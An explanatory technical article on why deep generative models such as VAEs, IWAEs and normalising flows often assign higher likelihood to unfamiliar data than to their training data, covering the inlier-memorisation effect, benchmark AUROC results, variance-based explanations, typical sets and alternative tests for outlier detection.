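# The inlier-memorisation effect in deep generative models, and why a trained model's likelihood fails to flag outliers

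## Using a learned density to find outliers

Outlier detection finds data points that depart markedly from the pattern of the majority. These points are called outliers, or anomalies, and the rest are inliers. Banks use outlier detection to look for fraud and money laundering, doctors to look for rare diseases, and network operators to look for intrusions. Analysts also run it on a dataset before training a classifier, so that outliers do not degrade the classifier.

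An old way to find outliers is to learn the probability density of the data, which is high where data points crowd together and low where they are scarce, and then flag the points where it is low. In recent work the density often comes from a deep generative model, a neural network that learns to represent the probability distribution of its data. The density the model assigns to a point is called the point's likelihood. Researchers reported in 2018 and 2019 that deep generative models trained on inliers alone can give unfamiliar data a higher likelihood than their own training data. When the training data already contain outliers, the outliers do get a lower likelihood, but only for a short period early in training. This is called the inlier-memorisation effect, a name that dates from 2023.

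### Two settings

Suppose a card issuer has a log of several million purchases. Some of them are fraudulent, nobody has marked which, and the issuer wants to find them. A model that learns the density of this log learns from the frauds as well as from the honest purchases. The log is a mixed training set, and the task of finding its outliers without any labels is unsupervised outlier detection. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *ALTBI*, write the distribution behind such a set as

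$$P = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{in}} + \alpha\,P_{\text{out}},$$

where $P_{\text{in}}$ produces the inliers, $P_{\text{out}}$ produces the outliers and $\alpha$ is the share of outliers. The issuer sees only draws from $P$ and has to work out which component each purchase came from.

In the other setting, called out-of-distribution detection, the training set contains only inliers, and the task is to decide whether a new input comes from the same source as the training data. A master's thesis, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), gives the example of a model that is trained on photographs of cars and trucks and then receives a photograph of a deer.

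The difference matters because each fraud in the log contributes to the training loss and the deer does not. Training pushes the model to give frauds a higher density, while the deer's density is a by-product of fitting cars and trucks. An explanation of why a model misjudges the deer may therefore not apply to the frauds.

Papers use these terms differently. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *ODIM*, use "semi-supervised" for training on inliers only, which Cho and colleagues treat as another name for out-of-distribution detection. Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *ADBench*, use "semi-supervised" mostly for training sets in which a few points carry labels. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, also distinguish outliers from out-of-distribution points. They consider it reasonable to call a point an outlier when its density is low, whereas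 an out-of-distribution point comes from a different distribution, which may well produce points that are not outliers.

### Likelihood as a training loss

A model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a density $p_\theta(x)$ to each data point $x$. Training searches for the parameters that make the training data as probable as possible. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, sets out the standard steps. If the data points are independent, the likelihood of the whole set is the product of the individual densities. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and because the logarithm is monotonic, minimising the sum is the same as maximising the product. Each data point then has its own term,

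$$\ell(x) = -\log p_\theta(x),$$

which is its negative log-likelihood, or per-sample loss. The training loss is the average of these terms.

If a model's density is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its loss on a sample $x$, the negative log-density, is $0.92 + x^2/2$. A point at 0 has a loss of 0.92, a point at 1 has 1.42, and a point at 4, far out in the tail, has 8.92. The model cannot lower the loss everywhere, because its density must integrate to 1, so a rise in one region forces a fall in another. The losses are informative when compared with one another, but their absolute values mean little. A density can exceed 1, which makes the loss negative, and a change of units shifts every loss by the same amount.

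This makes the per-sample loss, which training already computes, usable as an outlier score, with the highest-loss points the most likely outliers. Deciding which points to flag requires a threshold. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe the common choice, which is to set a density threshold so that the region above it holds a fixed share of the probability, say 95%. For the Gaussian above, that rule flags every point more than about 1.96 from the centre.

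### The objectives of a VAE, an IWAE and a flow

A Gaussian density has an explicit formula, but representing the density of photographs with thousands of pixels requires a neural network. Different kinds of deep generative model do this differently.

A variational autoencoder (VAE), the model that Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, treats each data point $x$ as the product of a hidden vector $z$, usually with fewer numbers than $x$. The hidden vector follows a fixed distribution $p(z)$, normally a standard Gaussian, which carries the name "prior". A network called the decoder turns $z$ into a distribution over data points, $p_\theta(x|z)$. The density of $x$ is then an average over every hidden vector that could have produced it, $p_\theta(x)=\int p_\theta(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz$, and with a neural network as decoder this integral is out of reach. So a VAE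 has a second network, the encoder, which takes $x$ and proposes a distribution $q_\phi(z|x)$ over the hidden vectors that probably produced it. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The expectation is the reconstruction term. The encoder produces a hidden vector, the decoder turns it into a distribution over data points, and the term is high if $x$ is probable under that distribution. The subtracted term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a non-negative measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It penalises the encoder for moving away from the prior, so the penalty is larger for a hidden vector that identifies $x$ very precisely than for a vague one.

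*Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov, 2015) shows that the gap between a data point's log-likelihood and the VAE's lower bound on it equals the KL divergence between the encoder's proposal $q_\phi(z|x)$ and the true distribution of hidden vectors given $x$, $p_\theta(z|x)$. The VAE loss of a data point is thus its negative log-likelihood plus the encoder's error on that point. A high loss can mean a low density, a poor guess by the encoder, or both.

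The same paper introduced the importance-weighted autoencoder (IWAE), which keeps the two networks of the VAE and tightens the bound. The encoder draws $K$ hidden vectors instead of one, and training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_K(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_K\sim q_\phi(z|x)}\left[\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_\theta(x|z_k)\,p(z_k)}{q_\phi(z_k|x)}\right].$$

The numerator of each fraction is the joint density of $x$ and $z_k$ under the model. The denominator is the encoder's density at $z_k$, and dividing by it corrects for the encoder sampling some values of $z$ more often than others. On average, the fraction equals $p_\theta(x)$. The bound is lower than the log-likelihood only because the logarithm of a noisy estimate is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true value. Averaging over more samples reduces the noise.

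Suppose two hidden vectors give fractions of 0.9 and 0.1. A VAE averages their logarithms, which gives −1.20, while an IWAE takes the logarithm of their average, which gives log 0.5, or −0.69. A bad draw sharply lowers the VAE's bound, but in the IWAE a good draw can make up for it. Burda and colleagues prove that the bound never loosens as $K$ grows and that, if the fractions are bounded, it converges on the true log-likelihood. With $K=1$ the IWAE is a VAE. The choice of $K$ varies a good deal in work on outliers. Kim and colleagues draw 50 samples, while the method in *Memorize Early, Then Query* (2026) uses two.

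A normalising flow does without the integral. It consists of invertible steps that together form a map $f$ from the data point $x$ to a vector $z=f(x)$ of the same size, and training shapes the map so that the vectors $z$ follow a simple distribution $p_Z$, typically a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the log-likelihood:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log p_Z\big(f(x)\big) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|.$$

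The term with $p_Z$ measures how probable the transformed point is under the simple distribution. The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches or shrinks a small volume around $x$, and its logarithm corrects the density for that change. In one dimension, let $f(x)=2x$ and let $z$ follow the standard Gaussian, whose density at 0 is 0.40. Because $f$ doubles the spacing between points, they are twice as dense before the map as after it, so the density of $x$ at 0 is 0.80. When a flow has many steps, the log-determinants add up, and designers choose steps whose determinants are quick to compute. Glow, a flow for images that Diederik Kingma and Prafulla Dhariwal published in 2018, appears most often in research on outliers.

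A flow computes the exact log-likelihood under the model, while a VAE and an IWAE compute lower bounds, and the IWAE's bound is tighter. Even when the log-likelihood is exact, the model's density may not match the true density of the data.

Some work uses a plain autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds its input and has no likelihood. For example, *What Drives the Inlier-Memorization Effect* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses the squared distance between a data point and its reconstruction as the per-sample loss. If a VAE's decoder distribution is a Gaussian with fixed variance, its reconstruction term is the same squared distance, up to sign, scale and a constant, averaged over latent codes sampled from the encoder.

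### Measuring detection: AUROC and ADBench

Losses from different models are not on a common scale, so comparing the models requires a measure that depends only on how each one ranks the data points. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen outlier has a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen inlier.

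Suppose five inliers have losses of 1.2, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4 and 3.6, and two outliers have losses of 3.1 and 5.0. The AUROC is the fraction of the ten outlier-inlier pairs in which the outlier has the higher loss. The outlier at 5.0 is above all five inliers and the one at 3.1 is above four, so the AUROC is 0.9. Suppose longer training then lowers the outliers' losses to 2.0 and 1.4 while the inliers' losses stay the same. The outlier at 2.0 is above three inliers and the one at 1.4 is above one, so the AUROC falls to 0.4. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is what random scores would achieve, and anything below 0.5 means that the outliers tend to have lower losses than the inliers.

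AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when outliers are rare. If ten of 10,000 purchases are fraudulent and a score places every fraud above exactly 99% of the honest purchases, the AUROC is 0.99. Yet an investigator working down the ranking would check about a hundred honest purchases before reaching the first fraud. Partly for this reason, many papers also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes account of the fraction of flagged points that are outliers.

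ADBench, which Han and colleagues released in 2022, is a public benchmark of 57 outlier-detection datasets from fields such as healthcare and finance. Of these, 47 already existed, and the other ten are new and consist of features that pretrained networks extracted from images and text. Most methods that build on the inlier-memorisation effect report their average AUROC over these datasets.

### The expectation

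Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) was an early application to neural networks of the idea that low density should mark unfamiliar data. Industrial users could not be sure that a trained network would stay reliable in routine service, because it might receive inputs unlike its training data. Bishop proposed a quantitative measure of novelty and tested it on monitoring oil flow in multiphase pipelines.

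In Zhang and Wischik's reconstruction, Bishop treated the problem as a choice between two sources, the training distribution with density $p_{\text{in}}$ and a distribution of novel inputs with density $p_{\text{out}}$. An input is suspect when the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is high. Since $p_{\text{out}}$ is unknown, Bishop assumed it was constant, reasoning that novel inputs could fall anywhere over a wide area. The ratio then rises as $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ falls, so the test reduces to flagging inputs of low density. In the same year, *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* (Roberts and Tarassenko, 1994) fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the normal states of a system and used it to pick out epileptic seizures in a medical recording.

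These early models worked with few dimensions, and *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) suggests that Bishop's success may have depended on his low-dimensional feature space. Classical density estimates such as histograms work poorly on images, which have many dimensions. VAEs and flows seemed to solve this problem because they can learn a density over whole photographs, and researchers applied the old rule to them. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the rule as the working assumption of all density-based methods, that normal data have a higher likelihood under the learned model than anomalous data. On that assumption, ranking the card issuer's log by likelihood should put the frauds at the bottom, and the deer should rank below the cars and trucks.

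## 2018–2019: Trained models find unfamiliar data more likely

In October 2018, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind tested the old rule on deep generative models in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained models on one collection of images and computed the likelihood of images from another. The training sets contained no outliers, so this was out-of-distribution detection. For several pairs of collections, the unfamiliar images had a higher likelihood than the training images.

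Two pairs of image datasets became the standard examples. The first pair is CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as dogs, trucks and horses, and SVHN, which contains street photographs of house numbers. Images in both have 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 numbers per image. The second pair is FashionMNIST, which contains greyscale images of clothing, and MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. Images in both have 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers per image. People can easily tell the two datasets in each pair apart.

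### The likelihoods in bits per dimension

Papers on image models usually report likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a higher likelihood. The figure is roughly the number of bits a compression program built on the model would need to store each value, compared with 8 bits for an uncompressed pixel value.

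Nalisnick and colleagues used a version of Glow small enough to fit on one graphics processor. It was still competitive, with 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images against 3.35 for the original. The averages were as follows.

| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
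| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test images | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test images | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training images | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.262 |

The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 needs, on average, 1.075 fewer bits per dimension for SVHN house numbers than for CIFAR-10 test images, or about 3,300 fewer bits per image over 3,072 dimensions. It also assigns SVHN images a higher average likelihood than the images it was trained on. A Glow trained on SVHN itself needs only 0.33 fewer bits per dimension for SVHN than the CIFAR-10 model does.

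A few extreme images could distort an average, so the paper also plots the full distributions. The whole SVHN distribution is shifted towards higher likelihood, as is the whole MNIST distribution under the FashionMNIST model.

The failure occurs in only one direction. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN, and one trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST a lower likelihood than MNIST, as the old rule predicts. The failure also occurs with other training sets. A Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, gives SVHN a higher likelihood than CelebA. One trained on ImageNet, a large, varied photograph collection, gives SVHN a much higher likelihood than ImageNet, and gives CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes) a modestly higher one.

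Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal in two other families of model, a VAE and PixelCNN, on both standard pairs. PixelCNN is an autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel from the pixels before it and multiplies the resulting probabilities. Like a flow, it gives an exact likelihood, so the reversal cannot be due only to the looseness of the VAE's bound.

The models do assign low likelihood to some inputs. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the negative log-likelihood of random pixels is 15.8 bits per dimension, far higher than for any photograph. For a uniformly grey image it is only 0.589, lower than for any of the image collections.

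### Concurrent results and replications

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, independently reported the CIFAR-10 and SVHN reversal in the same month, also with Glow. Their AUROC for likelihood was 0.075, far below chance. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, an IWAE bound with 16 samples gave 0.423, a milder reversal. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, also found the reversal in PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN.

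Two later papers repeated the tests on the standard dataset pairs. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used PixelCNN++, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) used ResFlow, a flow built from invertible residual networks.

| Source | Model | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | FashionMNIST against MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
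| Choi and colleagues | Glow; IWAE for the greyscale pair | 0.075 | 0.423 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | 0.158 | not tested |
| Ren and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | 0.095 | 0.089 |
| Kim and Yoon | ResFlow | 0.026 | 0.880 |

The reversal between CIFAR-10 and SVHN appears every time. For the greyscale pair, it depends on the model, and it does not occur with ResFlow. Kim and Yoon also confirmed the asymmetry, with an AUROC of 0.997 when they trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10.

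Likelihood does better on some other datasets. Choi and colleagues' Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10, reached an AUROC of 0.756 on CelebA and 0.938 on small ImageNet images, and it separated random noise perfectly. Hendrycks and colleagues' model was close to chance on CIFAR-100, at 0.524. Ren and colleagues found a milder failure with DNA sequences. They trained a recurrent network on sequences from known classes of bacteria and tested it on classes discovered later, where likelihood reached an AUROC of only 0.626.

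### Ensembles

The density a trained network assigns far from its training data might be peculiar to that network, in which case the densities of several networks should differ there. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glows on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights and averaged their likelihoods. The gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 hardly changed, because averaging reduces errors that differ between models and all five shared this error.

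Choi and colleagues also trained five models but penalised disagreement. Their score is the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC),

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)],$$

where the mean and the variance run over the models in the ensemble. An input whose log-likelihood varies a lot from model to model gets a low score even if its average is high. With this score the AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.075 to 1.00, and the AUROC on MNIST rose from 0.423 to 0.766.

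The success puzzled Choi and colleagues. In a toy test with Gaussians, WAIC fell steadily with distance from the centre, just as likelihood does, so they expected it to fail on SVHN too. Others have had trouble reproducing the result. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) computed WAIC with five of their own Glows and found that the SVHN scores overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 or exceeded them. Their training had differed from Choi and colleagues' in its optimiser and early stopping, but changing the first and adding the second did not help. Ren and colleagues got 0.221 on FashionMNIST against MNIST with five PixelCNN++ models. The two papers of 2018 agree on the reversal, which other groups have reproduced, but the evidence for the ensemble remedy is mixed.

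### Is the volume term to blame?

Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the two terms of the CIFAR-10 Glow's log-likelihood separately. The latent term, $\log p_Z(f(x))$, was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as expected. The volume term, the log-determinant, was much higher for SVHN, and this outweighed the difference in the latent term.

That made the volume term seem the likely cause, so they tested a version of Glow in which it could not affect the ranking. Glow's coupling layers scale and shift one half of the numbers by amounts that depend on the other half, and the scaling makes the determinant vary from image to image. They kept the shifts and dropped the scaling, which gave a constant-volume Glow with the same determinant for every input. SVHN still had the higher likelihood.

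They also followed the ordinary Glow through training. SVHN had fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10 throughout, so stopping early would not have helped. The training set contained no SVHN images, so the experiment does not show what happens early in training when outliers are included.

### The second-order analysis

Constant-volume flows are simple enough for an approximate calculation. Write $p^*$ for the distribution of the training data and $q$ for that of the unfamiliar data. The reversal occurs when

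$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

is positive. Nalisnick and colleagues replace the log-density with its second-order Taylor expansion around a point $x_0$:

$$\log p_\theta(x) \approx \log p_\theta(x_0) + g^{\top}(x-x_0) + \tfrac12 (x-x_0)^{\top} H (x-x_0).$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the log-density at $x_0$ and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the log-density curves. Averaging this over $q$ and over $p^*$ and subtracting cancels the constant:

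$$\Delta \approx g^{\top}(\mu_q - \mu_{p^*}) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Tr}\big[H(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\big],$$

where $\mu$ is a mean and $\Sigma$ a covariance matrix around $x_0$.

If the two datasets have the same mean, the gradient term vanishes, leaving only the curvature and the difference in variance. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have roughly the same mean, differing by less than 38 of the 256 brightness levels at every pixel position. Near a peak the log-density curves downwards, so $H$ is negative. If the unfamiliar data also have the smaller variance, $\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*}$ is negative too, and the product of the two is positive. The unfamiliar data then get a higher average likelihood because they stay closer to the shared mean, where the density is high.

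In a constant-volume flow with a Gaussian latent distribution of variance $\sigma^2$, the log-density is $-\lVert f(x)\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. The paper's derivation turns this into

$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\alpha_c^2\,\big(V_{p^*,c} - V_{q,c}\big).$$

The sum runs over the three colour channels. $V_c$ is the variance of the data in channel $c$, added up over the 1,024 pixel positions, and $\alpha_c$ is a number that depends on the network's weights. The measured variances are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, which gives

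$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\big).$$

The weights appear only as squares, so the result cannot be negative, whatever their values. Nalisnick and colleagues think this is why five separately trained models made the same error and why the gap persisted through training. They say SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

The formula also predicts that the other colour collections should have a higher likelihood than ImageNet under an ImageNet model, because ImageNet has the largest variance and nearly the same mean, and they do. Pulling every pixel towards mid-grey shrinks the variance, and doing this to CIFAR-10 and SVHN images raised the likelihood of both, as predicted. Uniform random noise has a variance of about 85 per channel on the same scale, more than CIFAR-10, and its likelihood is low enough to flag it as an outlier.

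The calculation is crude, as the paper acknowledges. A Taylor expansion is accurate only near $x_0$, while real photographs lie far from the average image. The derivation also ignores how a coupling layer's shift depends on the other half of the input. Without that dependence the flow is a linear map with a Gaussian density, so the guarantee that the weights do not matter holds for the approximation but may not hold for the trained network. The formula also does not cover the ordinary Glow, the VAE or PixelCNN. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) argues that this and later explanations together still do not account for why such different networks all give simpler images a higher density.

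### A Gaussian example

For a Gaussian model the expansion is exact, and the reversal appears without any neural network. Let the training data follow a standard normal distribution in $D$ dimensions, and let the model be perfect, so that its density is exactly that distribution. Let the unfamiliar data be normal with the same mean, 0, and a standard deviation of 0.5 in every dimension. The model's log-likelihood at a point $x$, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), is

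$$\log p(x) = -\frac{D}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac12\lVert x\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is about $-0.919D$ for every point. The second depends on the squared distance from the centre, which is the sum of $D$ squared coordinates. Each squared coordinate averages 1 in the training data and $0.5^2 = 0.25$ in the unfamiliar data. The average log-likelihoods are therefore

$$\text{training data: } -0.919D - \tfrac12 D = -1.419D,$$

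$$\text{unfamiliar data: } -0.919D - \tfrac12(0.25D) = -1.044D.$$

The log-likelihood of the unfamiliar data is higher by $0.375D$ nats. For a 32 by 32 colour image, $D = 3072$, so the difference is 1152 nats, or 0.54 bits per dimension. This is about half the gap that Nalisnick and colleagues measured between SVHN and CIFAR-10.

The two groups separate more clearly as the number of dimensions grows. In one dimension the gap is 0.375 nats and the groups overlap heavily, with an AUROC of about 0.30. In 3,072 dimensions the gap is 1,152 nats, about 29 times the standard deviation of the training data's log-likelihood (about 39 nats), so the AUROC is effectively 0.

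Swapping the training data and the outliers reproduces the asymmetry. If the model fits the narrow data perfectly, with standard deviation 0.5, the wide data's average squared distance from the centre is four times that of the narrow data. Their average log-likelihood is therefore lower by $1.5D$, or 4,608 nats, and a likelihood test detects all of them.

### The model never generates what it scores so highly

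A generative model can also produce new samples, but these do not resemble the data it scores most highly. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) point out that the CIFAR-10 model never generates images that look like SVHN. The FashionMNIST model gives an all-black image the highest density of any input they tested, but nobody has seen it generate one. Kamkari observes in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and the Likelihood Paradox* that FashionMNIST models likewise do not generate MNIST digits.

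The Gaussian example behaves the same way. Samples from the model lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$ from the centre, give or take 0.7, while the unfamiliar points lie about 27.7 from it. The model generates a point that close to the centre with probability below $10^{-424}$. The density there is far higher, but the region has so little volume that it contains almost no probability. Later work uses the idea of a typical set to develop the point that density alone does not determine where samples land.

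*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) objects to the phrase "sits inside of". It shows that CIFAR-10 and SVHN are trivially separable and concludes that SVHN is not contained in CIFAR-10. Separability does not rule out the variance explanation, because in the Gaussian example a threshold on distance from the centre separates the two groups almost perfectly, and the reversal still occurs. The paper also found the reversal less severe in flows that use dense networks in place of convolutions and coupling layers, which suggests that the architecture matters as well as the data.

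### How far the results reach

These experiments used images of at most 32 by 32 pixels and models from 2016 to 2018 that represented densities over raw pixel values. Kim and Yoon's results show that newer flows can still fail badly on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, can fail in a similar way. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) tested one trained on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, using its training loss as the outlier score. The model often reconstructed noisy pictures of textures accurately although it had never trained on them, so their loss was low.

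Likelihood can detect outliers well in tabular data. Choi and colleagues trained an IWAE only on normal credit card transactions and tested it on 492 fraudulent and 492 normal ones. Its likelihood bound reached an AUROC of 0.946, and WAIC reached 0.947. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) treats this as the general pattern for tables. A card issuer that can train on only honest purchases would therefore have less reason to expect outliers to receive higher likelihoods than someone screening photographs would.

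## 2019–2021: Whether a perfect density would flag outliers

The reversals of 2018 have two possible explanations. The true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs may have a higher density at house numbers than at its own photographs. Even a perfect model would then fail, and detection would need a test other than density. Alternatively, the true density at house numbers may be zero or close to it, and the trained models estimate it wrongly. Low density could then still flag outliers, but the training would have to improve. Researchers argued for both explanations between 2019 and 2021.

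Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so nobody can directly test whether it would flag outliers. The arguments rely instead on mathematics, simple distributions with a known density, and experiments that treat one trained model's density as the true one.

### Typical sets

The case against density starts from the difference between density and probability. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of about $3\times10^{-13}$. Any particular sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails is about 850 billion times less probable. But there are $2.4\times10^{23}$ such sequences, and together they have a probability of 9%. Nearly every run of 100 tosses gives close to 75 heads, and 100 heads practically never happens.

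Information theorists call the sequences that do turn up the typical set. Its definition uses entropy, the average negative log-probability of a distribution, $H[p] = \mathbb{E}[-\log p(x)]$. A sequence of $N$ independent draws is typical if its own average is within a small margin $\epsilon$ of the entropy:

$$H[p]-\epsilon \;\le\; \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}-\log p(x_n)\;\le\; H[p]+\epsilon .$$

For large enough $N$, this set has a probability above $1-\epsilon$. The coin's entropy is 0.562 nats per toss. A sequence with 75 heads has exactly this negative log-probability per toss. The sequence of 100 heads is the most probable one, but its value is 0.288, so it is not typical.

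Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the same thing happens with images, if one treats a single image as a long sequence of pixel values. For a Gaussian in $D$ dimensions with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a single point $x$ is typical if

$$\tfrac12\left|\,D-\frac{\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right|\le\epsilon .$$

The left-hand side is zero at a distance of $\sigma\sqrt{D}$ from the mean, so the typical set is a thin shell at that radius. In the Gaussian example, where the unfamiliar data have half the spread of the training data, the model's samples lie on the shell at $\sqrt{D}$ and the unfamiliar points near $0.5\sqrt{D}$, well inside the shell. With $D=3072$, the left-hand side is a few dozen for most of the model's samples and about 1,152 for the unfamiliar points.

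Image models have regions of high density that they almost never sample. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler that seeks out these regions in diffusion models and found images with far higher likelihood than those from ordinary sampling. Many were cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, although the training data contained no such images.

### The typicality test

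A neural network's typical set has no formula, so Nalisnick and colleagues estimated it from likelihoods. They took the average negative log-likelihood of the training data as the entropy $\hat H$. For a batch of $M$ new inputs, they computed

$$\hat\epsilon=\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p_\theta(x_m)-\hat H\right| .$$

The threshold was set by drawing 50 random batches of the same size from held-out inliers and choosing the value that 99% of them stayed below. The old rule flags only low likelihoods, while this test also flags likelihoods that are too high.

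The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged. The test flagged at most 2% of inlier batches. NotMNIST is a collection of letter images.

| Glow trained on | Unfamiliar data | 2 images | 10 images | 25 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
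| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8 | 69 | 100 |

The test needs batches because averaging over several images narrows the spread of the inliers' likelihoods. It is much less useful for judging one input at a time.

The typicality test also fails when outliers have the same likelihoods as the training data. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gave NotMNIST images almost exactly the same likelihoods as FashionMNIST images, and the test flagged only 1% of NotMNIST batches of 25. The same problem occurred with a Glow trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Nalisnick and colleagues called this a fundamental limitation of using the distribution of likelihoods.

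One of their side experiments supports the opposing view. The typical set is defined by the model, so strictly its entropy should be computed from the model's own samples. When they computed it that way, the detection rate for NotMNIST under Glow at the two larger batch sizes fell from 69% and 100% to zero. The samples' likelihoods were more spread out than those of real images, so the trained Glow differs measurably from its training data.

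The premise that likelihoods cluster around one value is also doubtful for photographs. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a density model on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels and found that log-probabilities varied widely. Densely textured images had the lowest values and sparse images the highest. A range of accepted values centred on the average must therefore be wide to avoid flagging ordinary photographs at both ends.

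### Testing for white noise

*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) proposed a different test. It treats an image as a sequence of $D$ numbers, subtracts an autoregressive model's prediction from each, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the error. If the image comes from the inlier distribution and the predictions are accurate, the resulting sequence is white noise, meaning that its values have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with one another. If the image is an outlier, the predictions miss some of its structure, and neighbouring errors stay correlated.

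The Box–Pierce statistic, which comes from the analysis of time series, measures this:

$$Q = D\sum_{l=1}^{L}\hat\rho_l^{\,2},$$

where $\hat\rho_l$ is the correlation between errors $l$ positions apart. A large $Q$ suggests an outlier. For images, Wang and colleagues kept only the gaps that compare a pixel with those directly above it, since the others add mostly noise.

This test can catch outliers that lie on the typical shell. Suppose the errors repeat a single pair of values whose squares add up to 2. The sequence's sum of squares is then exactly $D$, which puts it on the typical shell, but values two positions apart are identical, so $Q$ is huge.

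The next table gives AUROCs for single images. The deep model is PixelCNN++, except on TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), where it is the related model PixelSNAIL. The other model is a multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixel values. The two-sided test flags images whose likelihood is far above or below the inliers' median.

| Model | Test | CIFAR-10 against CelebA | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | TinyImageNet against CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet against SVHN |
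|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | Low likelihood | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Deep | Two-sided likelihood | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Deep | White noise | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Gaussian | Low likelihood | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Gaussian | Two-sided likelihood | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Gaussian | White noise | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

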